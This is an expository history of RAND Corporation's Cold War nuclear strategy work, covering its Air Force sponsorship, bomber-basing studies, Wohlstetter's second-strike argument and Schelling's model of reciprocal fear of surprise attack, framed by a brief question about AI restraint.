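# RAND analysts, nuclear stability and arms control, and the lessons for AI restraint

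## RAND, its sponsor and three kinds of idea about nuclear weapons

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California. In the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Air Force paid for most of its work, RAND's analysts developed many of the ideas that shaped how American officials thought about nuclear war. These ideas concerned how a force could survive a surprise attack, how two frightened governments might get through a crisis without either firing, and how the United States and the Soviet Union could limit their weapons by agreement. Their colleagues, and sometimes the same people, argued for larger forces aimed at Soviet weapons. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence, which RAND's *Our History* lists among the organization's current areas of focus. It is unclear whether defense analysts who study advanced AI will bring governments proposals for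 restraint or mainly plans for getting ahead.

### An independent body with one main customer

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the US Air Force, in the Second World War, worried that the scientists who had helped him would return to universities and industry after the war. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Arnold had thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget and pledged ten million of it to a new group of civilians who would study intercontinental warfare. By March 1946 Project RAND, short for "research and development", was at work as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, recounts that Douglas's managers soon saw the project as a liability, because housing the Air Force's advisers hurt the company's chances of selling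 aircraft to the Air Force. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation. The Ford Foundation helped with the separation by providing an interest-free loan of a million dollars and guaranteeing a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

The Air Force remained RAND's main source of money until 1962, though the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of developing nuclear weapons, came to pay for most of what RAND's physicists did. The Air Force gave RAND wide latitude. Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, quotes the first mission statement, which covered "the broad subject of intercontinental warfare, other than surface", a phrase that could include almost anything to do with bombers or missiles. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, Arnold also secured RAND's freedom to start its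 own research and to turn down Air Force proposals that did not suit its staff. RAND (1996), in essays for the fiftieth anniversary of its Air Force work, listed among its founding principles that it would choose its own subjects as far as possible.

This freedom had limits. Szalai notes that individual analysts could refuse an Air Force request but RAND's managers rarely did. Digby (2001), in *Early RAND*, reprints the memories of Ed Barlow, who ran a large study of air defense. By Barlow's account, Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, would not let the Air Force dictate topics, deadlines or answers, but he wanted no other client and expected findings to stay inside Air Force circles. When Barlow told him in 1960 that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, Collbohm said he could, but there would be no money to pay him.

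Two years later the Air Force found out how little control it had over RAND. Congress was pressing the service to spend less on consultants, and its civilian head, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein RAND in. Collbohm replied that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to close it, and Hounshell shows that the Air Force gave way. Analysts could therefore tell their sponsor unwelcome things about air warfare and keep their funding, but those with other interests had few other sources of support. The Air Force also had its own reasons to tolerate unwelcome advice. Szalai argues that it wanted scientific backing in its long contest with the Navy over budgets and over which service would deliver the atomic bomb.

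### Systems analysis and the people who practiced it

RAND's characteristic method was systems analysis, a structured comparison of courses of action by their expected costs, benefits and risks. RAND's contract asked for "preferred" methods of air warfare. In a talk from about 1955, a RAND speaker said that RAND and the Air Force read "preferred" as an economist would, to mean a method that does a given job for the least money or does the most for a given sum.

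In practice, a team of engineers, economists, physicists and others chose an objective, such as destroying a set of targets in the Soviet Union, and proposed forces that might achieve it. They compared the forces by estimating what each would cost to buy and run over its lifetime, and how well it would perform under a range of assumptions about the enemy. The speaker argued for mixed teams on the grounds that no one is expert in the whole of such a problem, so no one person's intuition about it should be trusted.

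The result of a systems analysis depended heavily on the objective chosen. For RAND's first large one, Edwin Paxson's team compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs to find which would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike. They recommended a large fleet of cheap aircraft of Second World War type. Hounshell judges the study a debacle. It ignored how little bomb material the United States had, and the pilots who ran the Air Force hated it because they wanted an advanced new bomber. RAND's staff came to call the difficulty of deciding what to maximize, and of knowing whether it was the right thing, the "specification problem". Charles Hitch, who headed the economics department, concluded that RAND should take on narrower, more manageable questions. RAND's work on one of these, where to base the Air Force's bombers, made systems analysis famous.

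Hitch is one of nine people who recur in the history of these ideas. With Roland McKean he wrote *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), which Robert McNamara read closely just before becoming secretary of defense in 1961. Alain Enthoven, another economist, helped to develop the budgeting system that grew out of the book. Albert Wohlstetter wrote the article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" and led the bomber-basing work, on which Harry Rowen worked with him. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age*, an early and widely read book on nuclear strategy. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who consulted for RAND and spent a year there, applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to threats and bargaining between hostile states. Herman Kahn, who came from the physics department, believed that a country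 could survive a nuclear war and in some sense win it, and he pressed for civil defense. William Kaufmann turned his share of a late-1950s Air Force study into a briefing that argued forcefully for targeting Soviet forces. Andrew Marshall distrusted his colleagues' assumption that Soviet planners reasoned like American economists, and he studied Soviet culture and habits in order to help win a long competition. Several of the nine later held government posts.

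### Bombers, missiles and the value of surprise

In 1950 the American nuclear force consisted of bombers. The first jet bombers had a short range, so the Air Force had to station many of them overseas, near their targets. Carl Builder explains in RAND's anniversary essays that bases close to the Soviet Union were also easy for Soviet aircraft to reach, with little or no warning. The bases were soft, meaning they had almost no protection against blast, so a few bombs could have wrecked a large part of the force on the ground. This worried Air Force planners less than it might have, because they assumed they would learn of a coming attack in time to get their own bombers away before the Soviet ones took off.

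They were in effect thinking of a first strike, a nuclear attack made before the enemy has attacked and usually meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing the enemy's best surprise attack. A force can be excellent for a first strike and nearly useless for a second. A hundred bombers parked on two unprotected airfields might devastate a country if they took off before the enemy attacked, but might contribute nothing if they were still on the ground when the enemy's bombs fell.

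Missiles made the difference sharper. Early guidance systems were so inaccurate that a long-range missile with an ordinary atomic bomb was a poor weapon. In early 1954 Bruno Augenstein of RAND, who had seen secret data on the coming hydrogen bomb, worked out that it would be compact and powerful enough to make up for the inaccuracy, and the Air Force began its missile program in earnest the following year. A bomber took hours to fly between the two countries and its crew could turn back, but an intercontinental missile took about half an hour and nobody could recall it. Leaders would have very little time to decide whether a warning was real, and any aircraft or missiles that needed longer than that to launch might be destroyed on the ground.

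Engineers protected the missiles themselves in two ways, by reinforcing their launch sites and by hiding them. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, originally stood on an above-ground launcher. Rowen argued for putting it in a silo, a reinforced underground shaft, and the Air Force agreed. The enemy knows where a silo is, so the missile's safety depends on how accurately the enemy can shoot. The Navy put its Polaris missiles in submarines, which went on patrol from 1960. Enemy accuracy hardly matters to a submarine's missiles as long as nobody can find the submarine.

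Governments also had to choose targets. They could aim nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, which is called counterforce, or they could aim at cities. Early Air Force plans made little distinction between the two. Szalai describes the "Sunday Punch", a plan for a single massive strike on Soviet cities, military installations and advancing troops.

### Restraint, stability and advantage

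Proposals about such weapons fall into three kinds. A restraint idea is a proposal that a state forgo or limit a capability it could have, usually on condition that its rival does the same. A stability idea weakens the incentive to attack first without requiring fewer or weaker capabilities. An advantage idea is meant to leave one's own side stronger than its rival.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, similarly divides governments' aims in arms negotiations into disarmament, stability and advantage. He traces each aim to a belief about why wars happen. People who blame arms makers and military lobbies want fewer weapons and weaker lobbies. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want to limit those weapons, and those who blame aggressive states want peaceful states to stay ahead. Maurer would class a treaty limiting large, accurate missiles under stability. Under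 the definitions above, it is also a restraint idea, since each signatory gives something up. This matters when the sponsor is an air force, because a service chief will feel very differently about building silos than about giving up missiles, even though both may serve stability.

Hardening missile silos can improve stability without either side giving up a weapon. One large bomb can destroy several unprotected launchers standing close together, but if the same missiles are in strong, widely spaced silos, an attacker must use at least one accurate warhead on each. The owner then has less reason to fire early for fear of losing the missiles, and the rival has less to gain from a surprise attack. But if the missiles are accurate enough to destroy the rival's silos, the rival's planners may see the hardening as part of a bid for advantage, because the owner could strike first with some missiles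 and keep the rest safe from reprisal.

A ceiling on missile numbers is a restraint idea, and its effect on stability depends on the numbers involved. Suppose that each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and that each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker who fires everything, one warhead per silo, leaves the victim with about 200 missiles and has none left. Under a ceiling of 100, the same attack leaves the victim with about 20. If 20 missiles are too few to devastate the attacker, the lower ceiling has made a first strike more tempting. Otherwise, it has not reduced safety. Robert Levine, an economist who joined RAND in 1957, makes the general point in RAND's anniversary essays that arms control might in some circumstances call for more arms.

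Equal limits can also favor one side. Maurer observes that states can seek equal limits on the kind of weapon that favors their adversary. A country with superior submarines gives up little by accepting a cap on land-based missiles, while a rival that relies on those missiles gives up more. In the 1920s the United States and Britain sought an advantage more openly, by holding Japan to a ratio of six to their ten in naval strength.

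More accurate warheads seem to belong among the advantage ideas, but they can also give a rival a reason to strike first. RAND worked extensively on accuracy, including guidance that an enemy could not easily jam, and the Air Force received the work well. Accuracy was appealing because the distance at which an explosion will crush a given structure grows roughly with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance does about as much against a silo as an eightfold increase in explosive yield. A missile that may land miles off course can threaten only something the size of a city, but one that can land within a few hundred yards can threaten the rival's silos. Supporters can fairly reply that accuracy allows smaller warheads and spares civilians, and that a government might want it purely for retaliation against military targets. But the rival has no good way to check. American satellites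 could photograph and count Soviet silos from the early 1960s, but no satellite could show a missile's guidance system or the intentions of the people who ordered it. A cautious planner who believes his missiles are at risk has a reason to fire them before he loses them, whatever the other side intended.

Maurer reports that some scholars think weapons cannot be divided into stabilizing and destabilizing ones, or that states cannot tell which kind a rival is building. This is largely right about hardware, since neither a silo nor a guidance system is inherently stabilizing or destabilizing. But a proposal can still be classified by considering the forces around it and what the rival can observe. It is easier to establish what a side would have had to give up by adopting a proposal. Silos and better guidance both gave the Air Force more to build, while a ceiling would have left it with less.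 Some stability ideas also required sacrifices, however. To protect its bombers from surprise attack, the Air Force would have had to abandon or rebuild many of its overseas bases, and Builder recalls that this advice was unpopular with many of its officers.

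## Second-strike capability: forces that can survive an attack

RAND's unpopular advice about overseas bases began with a request from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff in Washington. In 1951 it asked RAND how to acquire, build and maintain bases abroad as cheaply as possible for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers. Wohlstetter took on the work and came to think that minimizing the cost of the bases was the wrong goal. A base close to the Soviet Union might be cheap to run for years and then lose all its bombers in the first hour of a war. He and his colleagues asked instead which way of basing the bombers would let them destroy the most targets for a given budget, after subtracting those lost on the ground to a Soviet attack.

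### Four ways to base a bomber

The Air Force already planned to fight from bases closer to the enemy. By 1956 it expected to have about 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers that could hit a target some 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling. In peacetime most would be kept at about 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all that were ready for combat would fly to bases in Britain, Morocco and elsewhere, and return to those bases after each strike. All of these overseas bases were within range of Soviet medium bombers, and most were within 100 miles of the sea, from which attackers could approach with little warning.

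*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known as R-266, compared four ways of basing bombers. They could operate from forward bases overseas, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with tankers refueling them in flight, or from the United States with refueling stops at overseas bases. The analysts judged each system by how far its bases were from the targets, from the best places to cross Soviet air defenses, from American supplies and from the airfields of Soviet bombers. Forward bases had the advantage of being near the targets and the crossing points, but they were also dangerously near the Soviet airfields.

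A B-47 with enough tankers to strike at 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one operating within its unrefueled radius, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. Destroying 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would cost more than three times as much with a fleet that refueled only in the air as with one that landed to refuel. Forward bases saved on tankers but added more than half to the peacetime cost of a bomber wing, and their value depended on the size of the Soviet attack. With improved defenses, they were still more cost-effective than the tanker fleet if the Soviet Union used 30 atomic bombs against SAC, but not if it used 120. Bases farther back did worst, because bombers there needed more refueling to reach their targets and still had too little warning to escape.

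Refueling on the ground came out best. A refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a wing. Bombers stopping near enemy territory would spend two or three hours there at irregular times, so a Soviet planner could not count on finding them. But the bombers were also vulnerable at home. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a mass attack with 120 bombs aimed at SAC could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on American bases. With adequate warning, the loss would fall below 20 percent. They therefore wanted SAC to evacuate its bases automatically whenever the pattern of unidentified aircraft on American radar looked suspicious enough, without waiting for the national air-defense alarm.

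### What the Air Force accepted

General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the study. RAND finished the first phase in 1953, issued a short summary and briefed the Air Staff and several commands. An Air Force committee reported on the findings that September. By the time R-266 appeared in April 1954, the Air Force had already adopted the refueling-base idea for some of its medium-bomber wings. Over the next few years SAC kept fewer and fewer aircraft overseas.

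It is harder to say how much of this change RAND caused. Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the revision of Air Force plans to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons. They also noted that the Air Force already meant to operate its heavy bombers from home and use overseas bases mainly for stops along the way. The study influenced the Air Force by giving it a quantitative case for extending a familiar arrangement, rather than by converting it to a new one. By then, Air Force officers could see for themselves that the overseas bases were in danger.

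The Air Force brought many of its bombers home but was slower to change how it operated there. RAND had asked in 1954 for a separate SAC alarm and for bases farther from the coasts. Two years later, SAC's commander still decided whether to evacuate only after the air-defense command had declared an alert. RAND estimated that only seven of the 30 bomber bases the Air Force expected to have in the United States in 1957 would have adequate warning of an attack.

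### The home bases and the missile threat

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), or R-290, examined whether American forces could survive a Soviet attack and retaliate. The analysts designed hypothetical attacks as a competent Soviet planner might. In one, 148 bombers, most of them an older type, flew around or beneath the radar and destroyed an expected 95 percent of American bombers. In another, 56 bombers came in at night, mostly alone, through gaps in the warning system and destroyed or damaged 86 percent of the Strategic Air Command's bombers. The analysts did not think an attack was imminent, but they found the official war games unrealistic because the Soviet side tended to fly straight into the strongest American defenses.

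RAND identified four weaknesses. The bombers sat on a small number of soft, poorly defended bases. The radar network had large holes, especially to the south. SAC reacted too slowly to use even the warning it might get. If bombers did escape, SAC had little ability to regroup them at other airfields, provide crews, fuel and bombs, and send them to their targets.

RAND proposed some fifty remedies. It wanted a radar line across Mexico, bomber bases moved inland, and detectors at every base so that the first explosion at any of them would alert all the others. It wanted SAC to prepare alternate airfields and build concrete shelters for its aircraft. It also proposed a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers would take off on an uncertain warning and turn back at a set point unless ordered to continue. Without it, SAC would have to choose between ignoring uncertain warnings and risking war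 over a false alarm.

The measures depended on each other. Evacuation could save bombers from an attack by aircraft, which took hours to arrive, but a missile might give no useful warning. Shelters could protect against the inaccurate missiles that the analysts expected around 1960, but not against a large bomb dropped accurately by an aircraft. RAND therefore insisted on progress in all four areas, while conceding that many individual items were replaceable.

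The full program would cost $3.4 billion over six years, about 5 percent of the nearly $70 billion that the Air Force planned to spend on SAC and its defense. The Air Force needed to commit less than $60 million immediately, mainly for research, testing and items that took a long time to build. RAND declined to say whether the country needed more B-52 heavy bombers, fewer, or the planned number, and presented the study as advice on how to spend any given budget. This made the advice easier for SAC to accept, since it didn't require giving up any aircraft.

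SAC adopted some of the proposals, and by 1958 it was using the fail-safe procedure. The shelters made up about half of the program's cost, but SAC never built them for its bomber force. It preferred to keep some aircraft ready for a quick takeoff. By 1960 the Air Force was also recommending that part of the B-52 force be kept in the air at all times. RAND had considered this in R-290 and found it poor value, because spending the whole $3.4 billion on it would have raised the share of SAC's aircraft in flight only from 4 percent to 9 percent. The Air Force had accepted that its bombers must survive a surprise attack, but it chose to protect them in ways that suited an organization built around flying.

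### Why more bombers were a poor answer

An invented example shows why RAND put protection ahead of numbers. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers on 50 bases, 20 to a base. The enemy fires 100 missiles, two at each base, and each missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying the base and everything on it. No bomber takes off in time. A base survives only if both missiles fail, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. On average, 4.5 bases and their 90 bombers survive.

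If the country doubles its fleet but keeps the same bases, each base holds 40 bombers, and the same attack leaves 180. The country has bought 1,000 more bombers, but the attack destroys 910 more than before. If it instead spreads the original 1,000 over 200 bases, with five on each, the 100 missiles can reach only half of the bases. They destroy about 70 bases and 350 bombers, and 650 survive.

The enemy can respond by building more missiles. With 400, it could again send two to every base and leave only 90 bombers. The value of adding bases then depends on whether a new base costs more than the missiles needed to destroy it. The country might do better to strengthen its bases. If shelters cut each missile's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.1, an average of 810 bombers at the original 50 bases would survive an attack by 100 missiles.

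RAND found the same pattern in its calculations for 1961. Spending the $3.4 billion on aircraft would buy 90 more B-52s and 60 tankers but increase the number of bases the Soviet Union had to hit only from 55 to 61. With no bombers on alert, the larger fleet might destroy 8 percent or less of its urban targets in retaliation. The protected fleet could destroy 85 percent. Spending the money on dispersing bombers to 126 bases would double the number that survived one particular Soviet raid, but a somewhat larger raid would eliminate the gain.

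Shelters did far better against missiles. RAND calculated that the Soviet Union could destroy 80 percent of an unprotected SAC with 250 early missiles, but would need 16,800 if SAC put its aircraft in shelters able to withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch. RAND assumed that the missiles would typically miss by five nautical miles, and acknowledged that more accurate weapons would reduce the benefit. A shelter could also be more useful for a missile than for a bomber, which has to come out and take off. The Air Force later built silos for its missiles based on the same reasoning.

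RAND observed that both countries could protect their forces, so the United States could not be sure of destroying the Soviet force even by striking first. It still called the possibility of protecting the American force "the most important element of stability in the military situation". A large, exposed Strategic Air Command would give the Soviet Union a strong reason to attack, because the Soviet Union could defeat it only by striking first.

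Two years earlier, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) had described this danger as mutual. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of the American bombers. They argued that if SAC could hurt the Soviet Union only by firing first, Americans would become "trigger happy", and so would Soviet leaders, who would know this. A government might then start a war it did not want because waiting seemed more dangerous.

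### The argument in public

These studies were secret, and most readers met the idea through *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). The article argued against the widespread belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. It was written after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 and showed that it could build very large rockets. RAND issued the long version in 1958, and the journal *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter one in January 1959.

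Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on what a force can do after an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten obsolete bombers, each with a hydrogen bomb. Wohlstetter answered that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, a bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack. For the same reason, he thought the United States had misunderstood the problem when it responded to Sputnik by speeding up its bomber and missile programs. This matched the Soviet ability to strike first but did little to help American forces survive an attack and strike back.

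Wohlstetter then asked readers to judge Soviet plans by Soviet interests. Many Western writers imagined a mass of bombers crossing the Arctic through the main radar line, perhaps after days of visible preparation. Wohlstetter called such plans "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". A sensible attacker would avoid the radar, and in the 1960s it would have missiles that left the defender almost no time to react. Because the attacker could also choose when to strike, the defender had to be ready all the time, even for attacks it had not thought of.

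To retaliate, a force had to clear six hurdles. It had to operate safely in peacetime at an affordable cost, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get through the defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failing at any one of them made clearing the others useless. As a hypothetical example, if 80 percent of the remaining force cleared each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the original force would destroy its targets.

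None of the new weapons cleared every hurdle easily. The Polaris submarine was very good at surviving, but orders might not reach it. Minuteman, a solid-fueled missile then in development, would do well in dispersed shelters, but it was too small to carry many devices for confusing enemy defenses. Dispersal alone favored the attacker, because a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground might cost perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

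His last premise was that a government might rationally begin such a war. He argued that deterrence depended on how the risks of attacking compared with the risks of holding back. Soviet leaders might face defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or what looked like an imminent American attack. If they believed that a surprise attack would destroy most of SAC, they might judge it safer to strike than to wait. The prospect of terrible damage might not stop them, because the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

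Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence in the 1960s was possible but would take continual effort and might fail at critical moments. He compared two powers with vulnerable forces to gunfighters in a Western, who can each hope to survive only by drawing first. Schelling also analyzed this danger, in a model of mutual fear. If both sides protected their forces, that would remove the pressure to strike first and let each government wait for better evidence before acting on an alarm.

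Wohlstetter directed this argument at the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was arranging to place in allied countries in Europe, which had a shorter range than intercontinental missiles. He warned that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters and would be close to a wide range of Soviet weapons. They could contribute to a surprise attack but probably could not survive one, so the Soviet Union might take them for first-strike weapons.

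Some Air Force officers disagreed. Major General Dale O. Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, argued that with American missiles overseas, the Soviet Union could not surprise both the overseas bases and the United States. If it hit the bases first, the explosions would warn the United States. If it timed all its missiles to land together, those with the longest flights would have to leave first, and American radar would detect them while there was still time to fire from overseas. Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, calculated that a missile from Vladivostok could reach San Francisco in 24 minutes on a low path, and that radar in Alaska might detect it after 11. A second missile, due to land on Okinawa at the same moment, would leave Vladivostok about three minutes after that detection. In those three minutes Americans would have to recognize the attack, decide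 to start a nuclear war, launch from Okinawa and hit Vladivostok, but the flight to Vladivostok alone would take longer than that.

### Did Wohlstetter overrate the Soviet threat?

Wohlstetter's critics doubted that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack or would dare to. By Wohlstetter's account, the diplomat George Kennan called American concern about surprise attack obsessive. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought the balance was stable enough that he asked how little a country needed to spend to maintain it.

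The critics turned out to be closer to the truth about the size of Soviet forces. R-290's calculations for 1960 and 1961 used 250 to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles and 300 to 500 heavy bombers. In September 1961, after satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles. The Soviets had fewer than 200 heavy bombers. Soviet industry could have built many more missiles, but the government chose not to deploy the clumsy first models in large numbers.

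If the enemy in the invented example has 25 missiles instead of 100, it destroys 17 or 18 of the 50 bases, and about 650 of the 1,000 bombers survive without any dispersal or shelter. A small missile force could still have done serious harm, particularly along with bombers that slipped past the radar. But at the start of the 1960s, the Soviet Union could not have destroyed nearly all of SAC with missiles, which Wohlstetter and his colleagues had treated as a danger of the early part of that decade.

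The analysts had reasons for their error. RAND used figures at or below those of Air Force intelligence, which had itself underestimated Soviet progress on the atomic and hydrogen bombs. Its case for 1956 also didn't require a huge enemy force, since the night raid needed only 56 aircraft. Outsiders could make serious errors too. Because the facts were secret, Blackett wrongly dismissed reports in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. Secrecy also prevented RAND's critics from inspecting the estimates of Soviet strength that made its warnings so urgent, and those estimates were the weak part of the case.

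A government's willingness to take risks is harder to measure. RAND recalled that American officers in November 1941 had thought an attack too risky for Japan to attempt. Japanese planners had put their chances of success at Pearl Harbor at 40 to 60 percent, with most estimates toward the lower end, and Japan attacked anyway. This is good evidence that a government may take a terrible gamble, but weaker evidence about the Soviet Union, which was under no comparable pressure in the late 1950s and would have been gambling with its cities.

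Wohlstetter was least convincing on uncertainty. He argued that the defender's ignorance did not help to deter an attacker, who would know how many missiles it had and how accurate they were. An attacker would know this about its own weapons, but a Soviet planner would also have had to strike dozens of bases almost at once, in an operation nobody had ever rehearsed in full, and guess how SAC would react. RAND's simulated attackers sent follow-up waves to guard against bad luck. Real leaders would have had to risk their country on those waves working, and a modest chance of failure might have been enough to stop them.

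Exposed bomber bases were still a bad idea, because a few weapons can destroy a large force that is unprotected and concentrated. This was true whatever the Soviet Union had built by 1961. More accurate estimates of Soviet forces would have made protection less urgent and perhaps less expensive. The Air Force could have moved its bases and repaired its warning system without believing that deterrence was about to fail.

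John Loosbrock, the editor of the magazine *Air Force*, also used the alarm to argue for larger forces. His magazine, published by a private association of the service's supporters, reprinted the shorter version, Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), with a preface by Loosbrock. In it he argued against "minimum deterrence", the view that a modest force able to destroy Soviet cities is enough. He wrote that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". He rejected Wohlstetter's call for stronger conventional forces because, under the budgets of the time, the money would come out of the nuclear force.

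This was a selective reading. Wohlstetter had said that numerical superiority before an attack did not measure deterrence, and he had mocked the habit of answering every Soviet weapon with a similar American one. But the article made such a reading easy, because it described a grave danger in public while the inexpensive program for dealing with it remained secret in R-290. A reader who took in only the danger could reasonably conclude that the country needed more of everything. Wohlstetter did little to discourage that conclusion later in 1959, when he and Rowen argued for more forces. The preface is evidence of how one advocate used the argument, but not of how much spending resulted, since Sputnik had frightened Congress and the public before the article appeared.

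### Whether protection was a form of restraint

Advocates of second-strike capability wanted to make the nuclear balance more stable, but they did not ask the Air Force to have fewer bombers or less accurate missiles. RAND thought the United States should protect its force whatever the Soviet Union did, even if the Soviets left their own force exposed.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in 1954 that nothing in their analysis was a reason to delay the American intercontinental missile. RAND's report R-290 called the ability to launch a quick first strike against Soviet bases important. In 1960 Wohlstetter rejected minimum deterrence and wanted forces that could limit the damage to American cities if deterrence failed.

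The idea contained an argument for smaller forces, since a country needs fewer aircraft if most of them will survive an attack. In one of RAND's comparisons, which assumed weaker Soviet forces and a lower standard of retaliation, the protected fleet could do its job for less than SAC's planned budget, because the savings on bombers exceeded the cost of protecting them. The analysts chose not to present their work as a way to buy fewer bombers. They reported this result in a parenthesis, and elsewhere they advised against cutting the force to pay for protection, arguing that uncertainty about the Soviet Union called for a large SAC.

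Wohlstetter came closest to restraint when he doubted the value of expanding the announced deployment of Thor and Jupiter missiles. Even then, he mostly asked whether the money would buy more retaliatory power elsewhere. He also saw that protecting missiles could make agreed limits on them safer. A country might gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few extra missiles if both sides had small, exposed forces, but it would have to hide a great many if both forces could survive an attack. Wohlstetter supported exploring such agreements, so long as they did not replace the ability to retaliate.

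The basing study is therefore weak evidence that a military service will accept restraint from its own analysts. RAND had told the Air Force that its plans were dangerous, but had not yet told it to do without a weapon it wanted. The Air Force gave up some convenience and a favored way of fighting, and it resisted several of the more awkward changes. In return it got a force that was more likely to survive and a stronger case for funding.

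## Crisis stability: removing the reason to strike first

Wohlstetter's gunfighters each had something to gain by drawing first. Schelling asked whether they might shoot even if both would rather walk away. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), he imagined going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also had one. The burglar might want only to leave, and Schelling might be glad to let him. But the burglar may think Schelling is about to shoot, and shoot first to save himself. Schelling knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar knows that too.

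Two nuclear powers could be in the same position. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that the other may strike. According to Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), Schelling spent the summer of 1957 at RAND as a visiting consultant but wrote the paper in London early the next year, while on leave from Yale. RAND issued it in a series for work that authors usually did on their own time. The Air Force had not requested it, though it had requested the study of bomber bases.

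### When waiting becomes too dangerous

A government that prefers peace might still attack if it fears being attacked first. Suppose it loses nothing if there is peace, *a* if it strikes first, and a larger amount, *b*, if it is struck first. If it thinks the probability of an enemy attack is *p*, its expected loss is *p* × *b* if it waits and *a* if it strikes. Striking has the lower expected loss once *p* is greater than *a*/*b*.

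If both sides' bombers sit on exposed bases, a surprise attack destroys most of the victim's bombers. The attacker then suffers, say, 20 units of harm from the few that escape, while a country that waits and is struck suffers 100. The threshold is 20/100, so each government will strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 0.2, although it would much prefer peace. If both sides protect their forces, most of the victim's weapons survive and the attacker suffers 90 units of harm. The threshold rises to 0.9, so a government would need to be nearly certain of an attack to strike first.

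Suppose a radar station detects objects that have a 30 percent chance of being enemy bombers. A government would attack at once if its rival's weapons were exposed, but would check the radar first if they were protected. A government's threshold for attacking depends largely on how well its rival's weapons are protected, so each side has an interest in the safety of the other's weapons.

A government can decide to strike first because it fears that the other side is afraid. Suppose it believes that there is a 10 percent chance that the enemy wants war, and a 15 percent chance that a peaceful enemy will attack in panic. Each figure is below the 20 percent threshold at which a government with exposed forces strikes first, but together they make the chance of attack 23.5 percent. If the government's forces were protected, that chance would be well below the threshold.

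### Whether the fear compounds

Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could reinforce each other. If each side feared that the other was afraid of it, a slight danger might grow with every round of this reasoning until one side attacked. He tried to reproduce this with two rational players, and at first he failed.

In his first model, Schelling gave each side 1 point for peace and nothing if both attacked at once. A side that caught the other by surprise gained *h* points, and its victim lost the same number. He set *h* at 0.5, so that peace was the best result for both. He also gave each side a probability, *P*, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, mistaken ideas about its interests or an order sent in error. Both sides knew both probabilities.

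If the enemy intends to wait, attacking it is worth (1 − *P*) × *h*, because the attack achieves surprise unless the enemy attacks by mistake. Waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − (*P* × *h*). The side's own chance of error does not affect the comparison. Waiting is better as long as *P*, the enemy's chance of attacking by mistake, is less than 1 − *h*, which here is 0.5. If both sides have a 0.2 chance of attacking by mistake, both choose to wait, and fear adds nothing to the risk of a mistaken attack. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other attacks to forestall it, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too. The fear therefore either has no effect or leads straight to war, without building up gradually.

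This happens because the two sides know the same facts. If the risk of a mistaken attack is too small to justify striking, each side knows that the other knows this, and neither has anything more to fear. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. Real governments had no such shared knowledge, but Schelling assumed it because otherwise he would have had to specify what each side guessed about the other's guesses, and so on without end.

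He then found ways in which fear could compound. A frightened person's hand may shake, which frightens the other person, whose reaction frightens the first even more, but these reactions are involuntary. Fear could also compound in a government whose members would vote for attack at different levels of danger. Each rise in the danger would persuade a few more of them, and if the result also depended on who happened to be present, the probability of attack would rise gradually.

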